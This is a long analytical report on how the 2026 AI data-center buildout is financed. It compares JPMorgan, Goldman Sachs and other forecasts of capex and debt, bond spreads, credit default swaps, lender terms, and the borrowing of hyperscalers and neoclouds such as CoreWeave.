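Part of the 27% increase from $5.5 trillion to $7 trillion, in a little over five months, comes from a change in the period covered. The newest forecast drops 2026, when spending was a little over $700 billion, and adds 2031. The $7 trillion averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as the forecast for 2027. If spending stays at that level, the total for 2026 to 2030 would be about $6.3 trillion. The change of period would then account for roughly $0.7 trillion of the increase, and JPMorgan's higher expectations for the rest.

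JPMorgan's forecast rose mostly because the bank expects the spending sooner. In November 2025 it expected annual funding needs to pass $1.4 trillion by 2030. It now expects spending to reach that level in 2027 and then stay near it. The bank also expects more construction, at a higher price per gigawatt. Value The Markets reports that JPMorgan earlier forecast 122 gigawatts for 2026 to 2030. At a total of $5.1 trillion, that comes to about $42 billion per gigawatt, compared with $46 billion now.

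JPMorgan has twice changed its forecast of how the spending will be financed. In June it raised its estimate of debt because loans were covering more of project costs, more than 85% on average and over 90% in some cases. Debt was only 75% of the June total, presumably because companies build some data centers without a project loan. By November the total had risen by $1.5 trillion while the estimate of debt stayed at $4.1 trillion, so equity rose from 25% of the total to 41%. According to 中财网, Hamid and Rosenbaum expect cash-rich hyperscalers to put in more of their own money as debt markets approach their capacity.

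JPMorgan's forecasts for 2026 repeatedly proved too low. A year earlier it expected $300 billion of high-grade bonds for AI data centers in 2026, and its latest figure is $368 billion, 23% more. In June it expected the hyperscalers to sell $150 billion of bonds in the United States and the equivalent of $100 billion abroad, but by August its forecast for them was $317 billion. It also raised its forecast for other technology companies from $78 billion to $146 billion, mainly because the chip designer Nvidia had sold $25 billion of bonds in June.

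If the 2027 forecast proved too low by the same proportion, companies would raise about $550 billion. However, the earlier misses came while borrowing was accelerating, and JPMorgan expects that acceleration to end. Microsoft could also change the total considerably. In August the bank called it the biggest unknown because the company had not sold a bond since 2017.

### How much more the companies could borrow

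JPMorgan has published two estimates, based on different limits, of how much more debt the hyperscalers could take on. In August its analysts calculated that the companies could issue about $1.7 trillion more in high-grade bonds before investors became seriously concerned about holding too much debt from a few borrowers, according to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI*. In September the bank's asset-management arm estimated that six hyperscalers could add about $1.5 trillion without noticeable strain on their finances, according to 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元* (2026).

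JPMorgan's August analysis came just after spreads widened that summer, but the bank denied that insurers had reached their limits for individual borrowers. It added that the high-grade market was far less concentrated than in earlier credit cycles. Still, $1.7 trillion is a very large addition to this part of the market, about three times the $576 billion in outstanding bonds of the 31 companies that JPMorgan counted as borrowing for AI and data centers.

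Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at the asset-management arm, defended the borrowing. The six companies have less debt for their size than the average investment-grade company, although their share of the US investment-grade index has doubled in two years to about 5%. Aliaga thinks debt suits data centers that will be in use for five or ten years or longer. Aliaga also argues that at the three largest cloud companies, the value of contracts that customers have signed but not yet paid for is growing faster than capital spending. The AI company Anthropic alone had committed more than $175 billion to cloud computing. These contracts are good evidence of demand, but how much they reassure a lender depends on whether a few young AI companies can pay.

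Investors may demand a higher return on a company's debt even when the company can afford to borrow more. Jackson and Liu (2026), who also work for JPMorgan's asset-management arm, point out in *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* that technology bonds now have wider spreads than the investment-grade market as a whole, after a long period of narrower ones. By Aliaga's measure, the biggest of these borrowers have less debt than average, yet lenders charge their industry more than average.

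This seems to conflict with the November view that debt markets are approaching their capacity. One explanation is that the two statements cover different lengths of time. At $450 billion a year, $1.7 trillion of capacity would last a little under four years from August 2026, or until about the middle of 2030. Hamid and Rosenbaum's forecast runs to the end of 2031. Five years of high-grade borrowing at the 2027 rate would come to $2.25 trillion, over $500 billion more than the August estimate allows. The market could therefore have plenty of capacity for 2027 but not enough for the whole plan.

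This calculation may make the limit look tighter than it is. Companies other than the hyperscalers will issue some of the $450 billion, and some will replace bonds that fall due. The high-grade market also grows by 4% to 5% a year, according to JPMorgan strategists quoted in Treasury & Risk (2025). If investors limit each borrower to a fixed share of their portfolios, the dollar limits grow at about the same rate, or by roughly a quarter over five years.

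In June, Goldman Sachs raised a similar concern in *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role* (2026), suggesting that hyperscalers might saturate the credit markets where bonds trade easily and reach limits on how much investors will hold from one issuer. It saw more private finance as the answer. Infrastructure funds had raised a record $221 billion in 2025, and Goldman thought their assets could reach $3 trillion by 2030. JPMorgan's June forecast also relied heavily on private money, but in November the bank assigned all of the additional cost to equity.

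JPMorgan earns fees from bond sales, so it gains if companies and investors believe there is room for more. In August it was also recommending that clients hold more Oracle debt than usual, despite Oracle's near-junk spread. The $1.7 trillion figure therefore deserves some caution. The claim that debt markets are nearing their limit deserves more trust, because a bank earns no underwriting fee when a company pays for a data center from its own cash flow. It is less clear how strongly Hamid and Rosenbaum made that claim, because 东方财富网 says the bond market is already close to its ceiling, while 中财网 says markets are approaching their limit.

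### Do the rival forecasts count the same companies?

Goldman Sachs expects hyperscaler capex to rise by 50% in 2027, to $1.2 trillion. Entext, a research firm in London, expects growth to slow to about 25%. Other forecasts from 2026 span a similar range.

| Forecast | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, June | Hyperscalers | $650 billion | Over $1.1 trillion | About 70% or more |
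| UBS, June | AI-related capex | $820 billion | $990 billion | 21% |
| Consensus, from PIMCO | Five largest hyperscalers | $690 billion | $870 billion | 26% |
| JPMorgan, November | AI-related capex | Over $700 billion (implied) | $1.4 trillion | Nearly 100% |
| Goldman Sachs, reported in November | Hyperscalers | $800 billion (implied) | $1.2 trillion | 50% |
| Entext, reported in November | Apparently hyperscalers | – | – | About 25% |

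The UBS forecast, which investingLive (2026) reports, came with a warning that both of its figures could prove too low.

JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs probably do not count the same companies. JPMorgan's $1.4 trillion is for AI-related spending in general, which could include neoclouds and data-center developers as well as hyperscalers. In June, JPMorgan separately forecast hyperscaler capex of more than $1.1 trillion for 2027, close to Goldman's figure. Counting more companies could explain why JPMorgan's November total is $200 billion higher than Goldman's.

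It cannot explain the difference in growth. Goldman's forecast implies that the hyperscalers alone are spending $800 billion in 2026, whereas JPMorgan's implies not much more than $700 billion for what should be a larger group. JPMorgan may be leaving out non-AI capex, such as Amazon's warehouses. If it isn't, the two banks disagree about spending in 2026 as well as about growth. S&P's December forecast adds to the confusion by putting spending at more than $1.4 trillion for six hyperscalers alone.

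Entext and Goldman Sachs seem to disagree about future capex. If both are describing the hyperscalers, Entext's 25% growth rate would raise capex from Goldman's base of $800 billion to $1 trillion, $200 billion less than Goldman expects. Entext's rate is close to the midyear consensus that PIMCO reports, so it is not unusually pessimistic. But analysts spent much of 2026 raising their forecasts. The consensus for 2026 rose from roughly $480 billion at the start of the year to nearly $690 billion, and anyone who assumed a slowdown would have been wrong.

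If capex were $200 billion lower, borrowing could fall by a much larger percentage than spending, because companies could borrow less and still put in the same amount of cash. If the whole $200 billion came out of the $450 billion of high-grade bonds, that borrowing would fall by 44%. The actual effect in 2027 would probably be smaller, since companies will also be raising money for what they plan to build in 2028.

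Forecasts over longer periods are even harder to compare. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* sets several of them side by side:

- McKinsey, a consultancy, projects nearly $7 trillion of spending on data centers by 2030.
- Goldman Sachs expects $5.3 trillion of capex from 2025 through 2030, up from $4.5 trillion before companies reported their results for the first quarter of 2026.
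- Morgan Stanley forecasts $2.9 trillion through 2028, with $1.5 trillion of it from outside the hyperscalers' own cash flow.

By Morgan Stanley's figures, outside money would pay for about 52% of the cost, close to the 59% implied by JPMorgan's latest forecast. The two banks disagree much more about the total. If spending stays flat after 2027, JPMorgan's forecast comes to about $3.5 trillion for 2026 to 2028 alone.

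Estimates of physical capacity differ too. The property company JLL expects worldwide data-center capacity to rise from 103 gigawatts to 200 by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026). That would add 97 gigawatts, while JPMorgan forecasts an addition of 151 over a period that ends a year later. The energy research group BloombergNEF estimates that US demand alone will reach about 118 gigawatts in 2030 and 207 in 2033, according to Walton's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026). That increase of about 30 gigawatts a year is close to the average annual addition in JPMorgan's forecast.

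### What flat spending in 2028 would mean

JPMorgan predicts that quarterly capex will level off by early 2028, but the annual total could still grow that year. If quarterly spending rose in even steps from $270 billion to $430 billion during 2027, the year's total would be $1.4 trillion. If it then stayed at $430 billion a quarter throughout 2028, that year's total would be $1.72 trillion, 23% more than in 2027.

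Some other forecasters are cautious about 2028. Morgan Stanley expects growth in the cloud companies' capex to drop to 12% that year. In the same example, applying that rate to the $1.4 trillion would give average quarterly spending of about $390 billion, less than at the end of 2027. Vicky Redwood of the consultancy Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10% in 2028, which would reduce the quarterly average to $315 billion. She estimates that this would take only 0.1 percentage points off US economic growth, but expects more damage in Asian economies that depend on supplying the equipment.

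JPMorgan's five-year total of $7 trillion may imply that spending will fall after 2028. If companies spent $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.72 trillion in 2028, they could spend only about $1.3 trillion a year from 2029 to 2031 to stay within that total. The bank may instead expect quarterly spending to level off at a lower amount than in this example, or its annual and five-year figures may not cover exactly the same costs.

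Bank of America expects data-center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028, according to *Hyperscaler debt issuance in 2026 is almost 70% of Treasury Bond Issuance* (Mark, 2026). If the two banks count roughly the same spending, that would be 50% above JPMorgan's forecast for 2027, with no sign of a plateau.

Two Chinese companies are showing early signs of restraint. Alibaba has said that it may lower its target of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide, and Tencent has begun to consider how to get more out of its AI spending in 2028. 东方财富网 takes this as support for JPMorgan's forecast, but the support is weak because the forecast depends mainly on the much larger American companies.

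If spending levels off, bondholders could predict the supply of new debt more easily than in 2026. Aliaga also expects slower capex growth to relieve the pressure on the companies' free cash flow. But chip suppliers would suffer, because their sales have grown along with capex. Hamid and Rosenbaum think companies may go through a period of forecasting no increase in spending for the following quarter, and say investors' reaction is hard to predict. In the 2025 forecast, Hamid's team most feared a repeat of the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more fiber-optic capacity than they could sell and many of them defaulted.

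## What creditors now ask before they lend

Brill considers the central credit risk in AI to be building ahead of demand, as the telecom companies did, whether or not the hyperscalers can meet their own obligations. In November, when CNBC also reported closer scrutiny, Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported that lenders were testing whether borrowers' cash flows would survive an economic downturn. They were also checking project contracts for service obligations, operating deadlines and the conditions under which a large technology customer could cut back or leave.

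Suppose a data center earns $130 million a year after running costs and owes its lenders $100 million a year. If its income falls by 20%, it still has $104 million, which is just enough. If its income falls by 25%, it has $97.5 million and cannot pay in full. Lenders then need to know whether the contracts require anyone else to make up the difference.

### Why bondholders care whether shareholders gain

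Creditors ask whether AI spending creates value for shareholders, even though bondholders are owed the same interest and principal however profitable AI becomes. They ask because shareholders absorb losses first. Shareholders own the value of a company beyond its debts, and the smaller that cushion is, the less has to go wrong before lenders lose money.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion owes $30 billion and borrows another $20 billion to build data centers. If the data centers turn out to be worth only $10 billion, shareholders lose $10 billion, and debt rises from 30% of the company's value to 45%. If they turn out to be worth $30 billion, shareholders gain $10 billion, but debt still rises to 38%.

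Bondholders would therefore want at least proof of shareholder value. By this measure, the company's existing lenders are more exposed even when the project succeeds, and they would probably have preferred the company to sell new shares. This gives them another reason to care about the share price, because a company can raise money without borrowing when its share price is high.

S&P considers the return on AI investment critical to its ratings, but the six biggest hyperscalers do not publish a figure for it, as Nangle reports in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (2026). S&P suggests that the companies may find the return hard to calculate or may choose not to share it. S&P therefore bases its ratings on the assumption that the investments will pay off, and sets limits on how much debt, leasing and power purchasing each company can take on relative to its EBITDA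 before a downgrade.

Earlier in the boom, according to Brill, investors often took a bigger spending plan as a sign of ambition and future growth. More recently they have paid more attention to how the spending affects cash flow and debt.

### The terms that selective lenders want

Brill says credit investors increasingly want faster repayment of principal, completed projects, stronger leases and more collateral protection. Invesco may hold debt of the companies Brill discusses, and it plans to buy more. It would gain from stricter terms and lower prices on new debt, although lower prices would hurt the bonds it already owns.

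Faster repayment, or amortization, protects a lender against assets that lose value before the borrower has paid for them, which is a serious problem with AI chips. The table shows a $100 million loan against chips that cost $125 million and are assumed to lose a quarter of their remaining value each year.

| Years after the loan | Value of the chips | Debt if the borrower repays at the end | Debt if the borrower repays $20 million a year |
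|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $94 million | $100 million | $80 million |
| 2 | $70 million | $100 million | $60 million |
| 3 | $53 million | $100 million | $40 million |
| 4 | $40 million | $100 million | $20 million |

If a loan is due in a single final payment and the borrower defaults after three years, the lender can recover only about half of it by selling the chips. When the borrower repays part of the loan each year, the chips are always worth more than the remaining debt.

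Faster repayment also reduces the risk that a loan will outlast the customer contracts that pay for it. Schmedders points out in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (2026) that one of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. The lenders are betting that CoreWeave will find new customers for aging chips, or that Nvidia will keep its promise to buy the company's unsold capacity until 2032.

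Lenders prefer completed projects because a construction site earns no rent. At 7% interest, a $1 billion loan for a half-built data center costs $70 million per year of delay, and the borrower must find that money elsewhere. A delay can also make the project miss a deadline in its tenant contract. This risk probably grew in November, when the US midterm results made lenders more anxious about oversight of data centers, according to Reuters. Baird Equity Research named Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that delays or construction bans could affect.

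Banks often lend during construction, and insurers and funds take over the debt later. If more of those investors insist on waiting for a finished building, banks must keep the riskiest loans for longer and have less room for new ones.

Stronger leases protect creditors if a tenant leaves, and the lease terms can matter more than the tenant's wealth. Oracle has the weakest finances of the five main hyperscalers, but Fitch gave Oracle's Michigan data center its highest score for this kind of project because the rent guarantee is unconditional, according to iTiger, a brokerage's news site. Meta is much stronger financially, but it can leave its Hyperion data center in Louisiana every four years if it covers any shortfall below an agreed sale value. According to the analysis iTiger reports, a famous backer can make a deal look safer than it is when the tenant has a right to leave.

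Collateral reduces the loss after a default. A lender's expected loss is:

expected loss = chance of default × (1 − share of the loan recovered)

If a loan has a 10% chance of default and the lender would recover 40% of it, the expected loss is 6% of the loan. Collateral that raises the recovery to 80% cuts the expected loss to 2%. Chips protect lenders less than this example suggests, because the events that would ruin a neocloud could also lower the price of its chips. If companies have built too much computing capacity, many lenders may be trying to sell similar chips at once. Faster repayment is more reliable in that case, because the lender has already received part of the money.

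Invesco is also holding cash back because Brill expects prices to keep falling as more borrowers compete for capital. By waiting, it gives up the extra yield that corporate bonds pay over government debt. But if that gap widens by a few basis points, the fall in bond prices can cancel a year of the extra income, so even an investor who expects only a small decline may prefer to wait. If many investors wait, they help cause the decline they expect.

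Most of the contract terms apply to loans for particular projects. The ordinary bonds of a company like Alphabet typically have no collateral, and the company repays the principal when they mature. Buyers of those bonds can ask for a higher yield or buy something else. In Portfolio Adviser's *Artemis's Snowden* (2026), Stephen Snowden, head of fixed income at the British fund manager Artemis, explains why he chose the debt of a software provider and a data-center company over that of the hyperscalers. One of Artemis's clients disagreed, arguing that Alphabet and Microsoft were excellent borrowers and that their spreads were too wide, which would make their bonds a bargain. Funds that track an index have much less choice.

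### Banks near their limits

Mills reports in *Wall Street hits its limit on debt-fueled AI spending* (2026) that by mid-October banks had begun to hold back to avoid lending too much to one industry. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that the bank was tightening credit. About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data-center campus had recently fallen to prices that suggest distress.

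A bank can reach its limit for an industry even if every loan looks sound, because one event could harm many borrowers at once. Reuters reported that JPMorgan's loans in the property category that includes data centers had grown to $29 billion by the end of September. That was 12% of its commercial real estate loans, up from 8% three years earlier. This is an imperfect measure of the bank's AI lending, since the category includes other buildings and leaves out loans for chips.

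Banks can make room for new loans by selling or insuring existing ones, and both became harder in October. Bankers had growing difficulty passing AI risk to insurers and other investors, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). Credit default swaps, which insure against default, also became more expensive. Five-year swaps on Oracle reached a record 288 basis points in mid-October, according to 凤凰网's *AI还在疯狂烧钱，华尔街开始担心* (2026), above the July record of 212 reported by Axios. A bank that lent to Oracle at a spread of 250 basis points and insured the whole loan at 288 would lose 0.38% of the loan a year.

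The trading firm Citadel Securities warned clients that even the technology giants could be drawn in, because they support so many projects with their own balance sheets. It was concerned that technology executives expected to raise more than asset managers would be willing to take on, though it did not predict a credit crunch. 金融界 notes that the giants raised tens of billions of dollars the same week.

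Conditions tightened again in early November. On November 5, the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, lost $2.5 trillion in market value. Four days later, Reuters reported that some banks that had been eager to finance AI deals a few weeks earlier were now reluctant to do more, even with guarantees from companies such as Google and Anthropic. Two of its sources said the change had come within days.

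A guarantee from Google greatly reduces the risk that a loan will go unpaid, but it does not increase the amount a bank can lend. If a bank already has many loans that depend on Google, the guarantee may even use up what little the bank can still lend against that company's credit. Chris Poggi, a finance partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told Reuters that debt investors' books were full and that they were considering whether they had already lent all they would this year. Some of the reluctance may therefore fade in January, when lenders have new annual budgets.

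The Reuters report does not name the reluctant banks or give the amount of lending they refused. By the 29th of that month, companies had issued $80 billion of AI-related debt, well above a typical month in 2026, so there was no general refusal to lend. The evidence is consistent with some banks having reached their lending limits while other investors kept buying the debt.

Weaker borrowers had to accept different terms. The neocloud Nebius considered selling high-yield bonds in September but dropped the plan in October. That month it arranged a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup, partly to pay for data centers and chips. The loan gave Citigroup collateral and a senior claim, the kind of protection that Brill describes.

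PIMCO reduced its holdings before prices fell. In 2025 its funds put about $18 billion into debt for Meta's Hyperion project, and in April 2026 they added $10 billion of debt for an Oracle data center. By late October PIMCO had sold about half of each position at a profit, according to Schmedders. That implies sales of roughly $14 billion.

PIMCO may have lost some confidence in the projects, or it may have wanted less money in two very large investments that had risen in price. It kept about $14 billion of the debt and sold the rest to other investors at a gain. Those sales raised no new money for construction and left the buyers with less to spend on new AI debt.

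### Does credit set the pace of construction?

Brill argues that the pace of AI construction depends partly on whether investors in debt markets remain willing to lend. A year earlier, UBS's *AI growth intact despite rising debt funding* made the related argument that rising credit risk premiums would discourage managers from borrowing too much.

Higher borrowing costs have done very little to slow the hyperscalers' spending. The spread on their ten-year debt widened by about 50 basis points between the start of 2026 and early November, according to a Bank of America analyst quoted by Reuters. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027. An extra 50 basis points on that debt would cost $2.1 billion a year, or less than 0.2% of the $1.2 trillion that Goldman expects them to spend on capex. A company that fears falling behind in AI is unlikely to cancel a data center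 over an increase that small.

The amount hyperscalers can borrow matters much more. If Goldman is right, debt will equal 35% of their capex in 2027, up from about 31% in 2026. Without new debt, they would have about $780 billion to spend in 2027, slightly less than the $800 billion they are spending in 2026. On these figures, they could keep building at about the current rate without credit, but they need it for nearly all of the growth Goldman expects.

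The hyperscalers could also use their savings. In November 2025 JPMorgan estimated that they held about $350 billion in cash and other liquid investments, according to The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech’s AI spending spills into bond market* (2025). Spending that money would replace most of one year's borrowing, but they could do this only once and would want to keep some in reserve. Brill expects their borrowing needs to start falling in 2028 and their combined free cash flow to be positive again by 2029. If so, lenders will have the most influence during the next year or two.

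Bonds are already supplying more money than some forecasters expected. In December 2025, MUFG published a breakdown of how about $2.9 trillion of data-center spending from 2025 through 2028 would be funded. Hyperscalers' cash flow would cover $1.4 trillion, private credit $800 billion, and corporate debt only $200 billion. By JPMorgan's count, companies are raising $368 billion for AI from high-grade bonds in 2026 alone.

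The hyperscalers differ widely in how much they borrow. By Brill's count, Amazon issued about $99 billion of debt in 2026, including debt in foreign currencies, Alphabet about $80 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each. Microsoft issued none, though it was also building on a very large scale. But it depends indirectly on lenders because it rents capacity from companies that do borrow, such as CoreWeave. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to Schmedders.

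CoreWeave cannot build without loans. It had almost $50 billion of debt by October and was still losing money, according to 凤凰网. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $2.58 billion. Its net interest costs were $640 million, about a quarter of its revenue and slightly more than its net loss of $626 million.

The price of credit is an obstacle for a company like CoreWeave. The yield on its five-year bond rose from 10% in July to 15% in October, according to a magazine report quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). Borrowing another $10 billion at 15% would cost $500 million a year more than at 10%, a difference equal to about 5% of CoreWeave's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. Credit default swaps implied a more than 60% chance that the company would default within five years. Such figures usually overstate the actual risk, because sellers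 of the swaps also charge for bearing uncertainty.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that its signed contracts were enough to support its existing debts. He may well be right, since the company had about $104 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of June, roughly ten years of revenue at its current pace. But CoreWeave presumably has to build more data centers to earn much of that money, and it needs new loans to build them. Lenders could therefore slow its growth even if they expect it to repay what it already owes.

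Chipmakers can keep neoclouds building when lenders become cautious. According to Reuters, they typically guarantee the data-center rent and the senior debt that pays for the chips. CoreWeave's shares also recovered in October after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke in support of the company. The pace of neocloud construction thus depends partly on how much risk Nvidia will take to sell more chips.

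Monthly borrowing figures are a poor guide to the pace of construction. AI-related debt sales fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited by Mills, and then recovered. Companies raise much of the money in advance, so a month of low borrowing need not stop work on any site. A shortage of credit would have to last much longer to affect construction.

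Even a long shortage might affect who builds more than it affects how much they build. The research firm Gartner predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. If stronger companies bought their sites and finished them, construction could continue at a similar pace. But the buyers would need money for this on top of their own plans, which most of them are already borrowing to fund.

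## Can the bond market absorb the supply?

US companies with investment-grade ratings had sold $1.76 trillion of bonds by October 26, 2026, breaking the full-year record of $1.75 trillion set in 2020. 정 (2026), in *AI 투자에 美 회사채 발행 역대 최대...올해 1.76조 달러*, takes these totals from Bloomberg and gives $1.59 trillion for 2025. After inflation, 2026 had not yet set a record. Consumer prices have risen by roughly a quarter since 2020, so that year's sales would be worth about $2.2 trillion in 2026 dollars. But the market in 2026 did not have the support it had in 2020, when the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates almost to zero and promised to buy corporate bonds.

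The trade group SIFMA counted $1.9 trillion of US corporate bonds issued in the first eight months of the year, up 29.8% from a year earlier, according to Brill. That is more than Bloomberg counted in nearly ten months, so SIFMA must cover more kinds of bonds, presumably including those rated below investment grade.

The five main hyperscalers accounted for 2% of US investment-grade bond sales in 2024, 6% in 2025 and 11% in the first seven months of 2026, according to Vanguard data in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. They contributed to the record sales, but most of the bonds came from other companies, which were also borrowing more, some of them to pay for acquisitions.

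Brill puts this year's dollar bonds at $63 billion for Amazon, $45 billion for Alphabet and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. Amazon also borrowed the equivalent of about $36 billion in foreign currencies, and Alphabet about $35 billion. The total is $229 billion. In the article, published on November 30, Brill says Microsoft had not borrowed in 2026, but Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds on October 29, so the figures are evidently about a month old.

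Goldman Sachs' count supports this. By early November, it had counted $296 billion of debt sold by the five companies, including about $67 billion from five sales since October 29, according to 凤凰网's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). Subtracting those five sales leaves about $229 billion, which matches Brill's total.

### Why the counts of AI debt differ

Estimates of total AI-related debt in 2026 differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they cover different borrowers and kinds of debt. In the table below, *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) has the narrowest count, and *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) has the two widest.

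| Who counted | Amount in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Atkins | $182 billion by October 30 | The five hyperscalers' bonds in the US market |
| Goldman Sachs | $296 billion by early November | The five hyperscalers' bonds, apparently in all currencies |
| Bloomberg | Over $300 billion by October 26 | AI-related high-grade debt worldwide |
| JPMorgan | $368 billion for the full year | AI-related bonds in the public high-grade market |
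| A market estimate | $599 billion by late November | AI-related debt worldwide, apparently including high-yield debt |
| Federal Reserve | Over $680 billion by October | Debt related to advanced computing, in public deals and some private ones |

The Federal Reserve includes bonds sold under Rule 144A, which lets a company sell privately to large institutions that can then trade the bonds among themselves. It excludes Section 4(a)(2) placements, which a borrower negotiates directly with a few buyers. EconoTimes warns against treating the $599 billion as part of the $680 billion, because each total may include debt that the other omits. Goldman Sachs's own global figure, $687 billion, is close to the Federal Reserve's.

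It is also hard to say which debt is "AI-related". In September, full-year estimates ran from $300 billion to $570 billion, including debt from chip makers and utilities, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. If a utility builds a power plant that supplies both a data center and the nearby town, analysts have to decide how much of its bond to count.

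JPMorgan's $368 billion is the most useful figure for judging the public investment-grade market, because it leaves out debt that most buyers in that market would not consider. The Federal Reserve's figure is a better guide to how much credit the AI industry uses overall.

### Orders and prices from June to October

Investors were eager to buy in early summer. In June, Nvidia hoped to raise $20 billion in its first bond sale in five years and received $85 billion of orders, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia stunned Wall Street with a massive fundraising round*. It sold $25 billion, so orders were 3.4 times the amount sold.

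Order books tend to exaggerate demand because investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more. Banks also open a sale with a generous spread and narrow it as orders come in, and some investors then withdraw. In mid-August the share of orders that investors withdrew rose sharply, according to 金融界's *AI基建推动企业举债，美投资级债八月发行1452亿美元创同月新高* (2026). An AI program wrote that item from market data, so it is weak evidence, but professional investors described similar caution the following month. Companies had also sold $145.2 billion of investment-grade bonds by August 17, already more than in any previous August.

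The hyperscalers' spreads had widened over the summer and were near 78 basis points in July. In September, Goldman Sachs put the spread for AI-related issuers at about 115 basis points, when the average for the entire investment-grade market was 78. Because that 78 covers the whole market, it doesn't show that hyperscalers' spreads stayed flat after July.

Reuters, in a report carried by KSL.com, described the September market as split in two. Alphabet had needed a large concession to complete its August sale, while the insurance broker Aon received $65 billion of orders for $13.5 billion of bonds to pay for an acquisition. Strong demand cut the spread on Aon's 30-year bonds by 35 basis points. Russell Brownback of the fund manager BlackRock said some AI borrowers rated AA were paying spreads closer to those of BBB companies. Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors noted that several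 hyperscaler bonds had traded poorly after their sale, which gives investors a reason to wait and buy later for less.

The 37-basis-point gap between AI issuers and the whole market doesn't account for differences in bond length or credit rating. Hyperscalers sell longer bonds than most companies, and longer bonds usually have wider spreads. When Microsoft sold bonds in October, it paid 45 basis points over Treasuries for five years and 65 for ten. At that rate, the extra length of the hyperscalers' bonds would explain about 12 basis points of the gap. But most hyperscalers also have better ratings than the average borrower, which should narrow their spreads. AI borrowers may therefore be paying over 37 basis points more than equally strong companies do for bonds of the same length.

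Brownback attributed the premium to supply and demand. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, disagreed. Credit default swaps had become more expensive for hyperscalers but not for banks, the largest group of bond issuers, and Slok would expect both to rise if the market were only having trouble with the volume of bonds. He concluded that investors were reassessing the hyperscalers' finances.

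This is a good argument against a general shortage of buyers, but a weaker one against a shortage for a few companies, because an investor who already owns a lot of Meta debt can buy a bank's bonds instead. Lenders also use swaps to reduce their exposure to one company, and the more they have lent, the more of this insurance they need.

Swap prices rose again in October, when the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, SpaceX, Nvidia and Meta reached records, according to 金融界. Late that month, swaps cost 116 basis points a year on Meta's debt and about 275 on Oracle's, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). Assuming lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, Meta's price implies about a 9% chance of default within five years. Companies with ratings like Meta's have defaulted far less often than that.

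The average yield in Bloomberg's index of investment-grade technology bonds rose to about 6%, around 1.4 percentage points higher than a year earlier. More than half of the increase came from higher government bond yields. Microsoft's bond pricing implies a ten-year Treasury yield of 4.9% at the end of October, up from a little over 4% a year before.

Smaller and more specialized markets were under more strain. The safest securitized data-center bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of 2026 and almost 7% by October, according to Carolyn Campbell of Morgan Stanley. Data-center owners had sold about $22 billion of such debt, barely more than at the same point in 2025, while the boom in ordinary bonds continued. At least 18 data-center financings in the junk-bond and leveraged-loan markets had yields of 10% or more.

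John Yovanovic, who helps run leveraged finance at MetLife's investment arm, said buyers hesitate because borrowers and their banks do not mind offering a higher spread on the next deal, even though this lowers the price of the bonds investors have just bought. Buying early can therefore be a mistake even when a bond offers a good long-term return.

### The rush of sales from October 29

On October 29, Microsoft sold US investment-grade bonds for the first time in more than nine years, according to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026). The sale was a good test of demand for the strongest AI borrower, because Microsoft is rated AAA and had few bonds outstanding. *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026) reports that investors ordered more than four times what was on offer, which means over $100 billion of orders.

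Microsoft's new ten-year bonds had a spread of 65 basis points, narrower than the 85 it paid in 2017. But its new bond due in 2056 paid 95 basis points over Treasuries, while an older one due in 2057 was trading at 74, about 15 wider than at the start of October. Part of the 21-point difference arises because the older bond pays only 4.5% interest and so trades at a deep discount, which some investors prefer. The rest is probably extra yield that even Microsoft had to offer to sell this much debt at once. The next day, after Amazon and Intel published disappointing news, spreads on Microsoft's new bonds widened by 2 to 3 basis points, a loss of roughly 0.3% to 0.4% on the 30-year bond.

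The speed of the borrowing surprised Goldman Sachs, which had thought Microsoft would not need to borrow that quarter. In September the bank forecast $420 billion of hyperscaler debt for 2027, up 60%, which implied about $260 billion for 2026. The companies had passed that amount by early November.

The bank gave two reasons for the rush. In the third quarter, the five hyperscalers together spent more on capex than their operations brought in. Some were also raising money for 2027 early in case market conditions worsened. According to 凤凰网, Meta said in a regulatory filing that it wanted to secure capital before competitors used up the available financing.

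Early borrowing should reduce the need to borrow later, but Goldman Sachs has since raised its forecast for hyperscaler borrowing in 2027 to $440 billion. It expects about $300 billion more in financing for individual projects.

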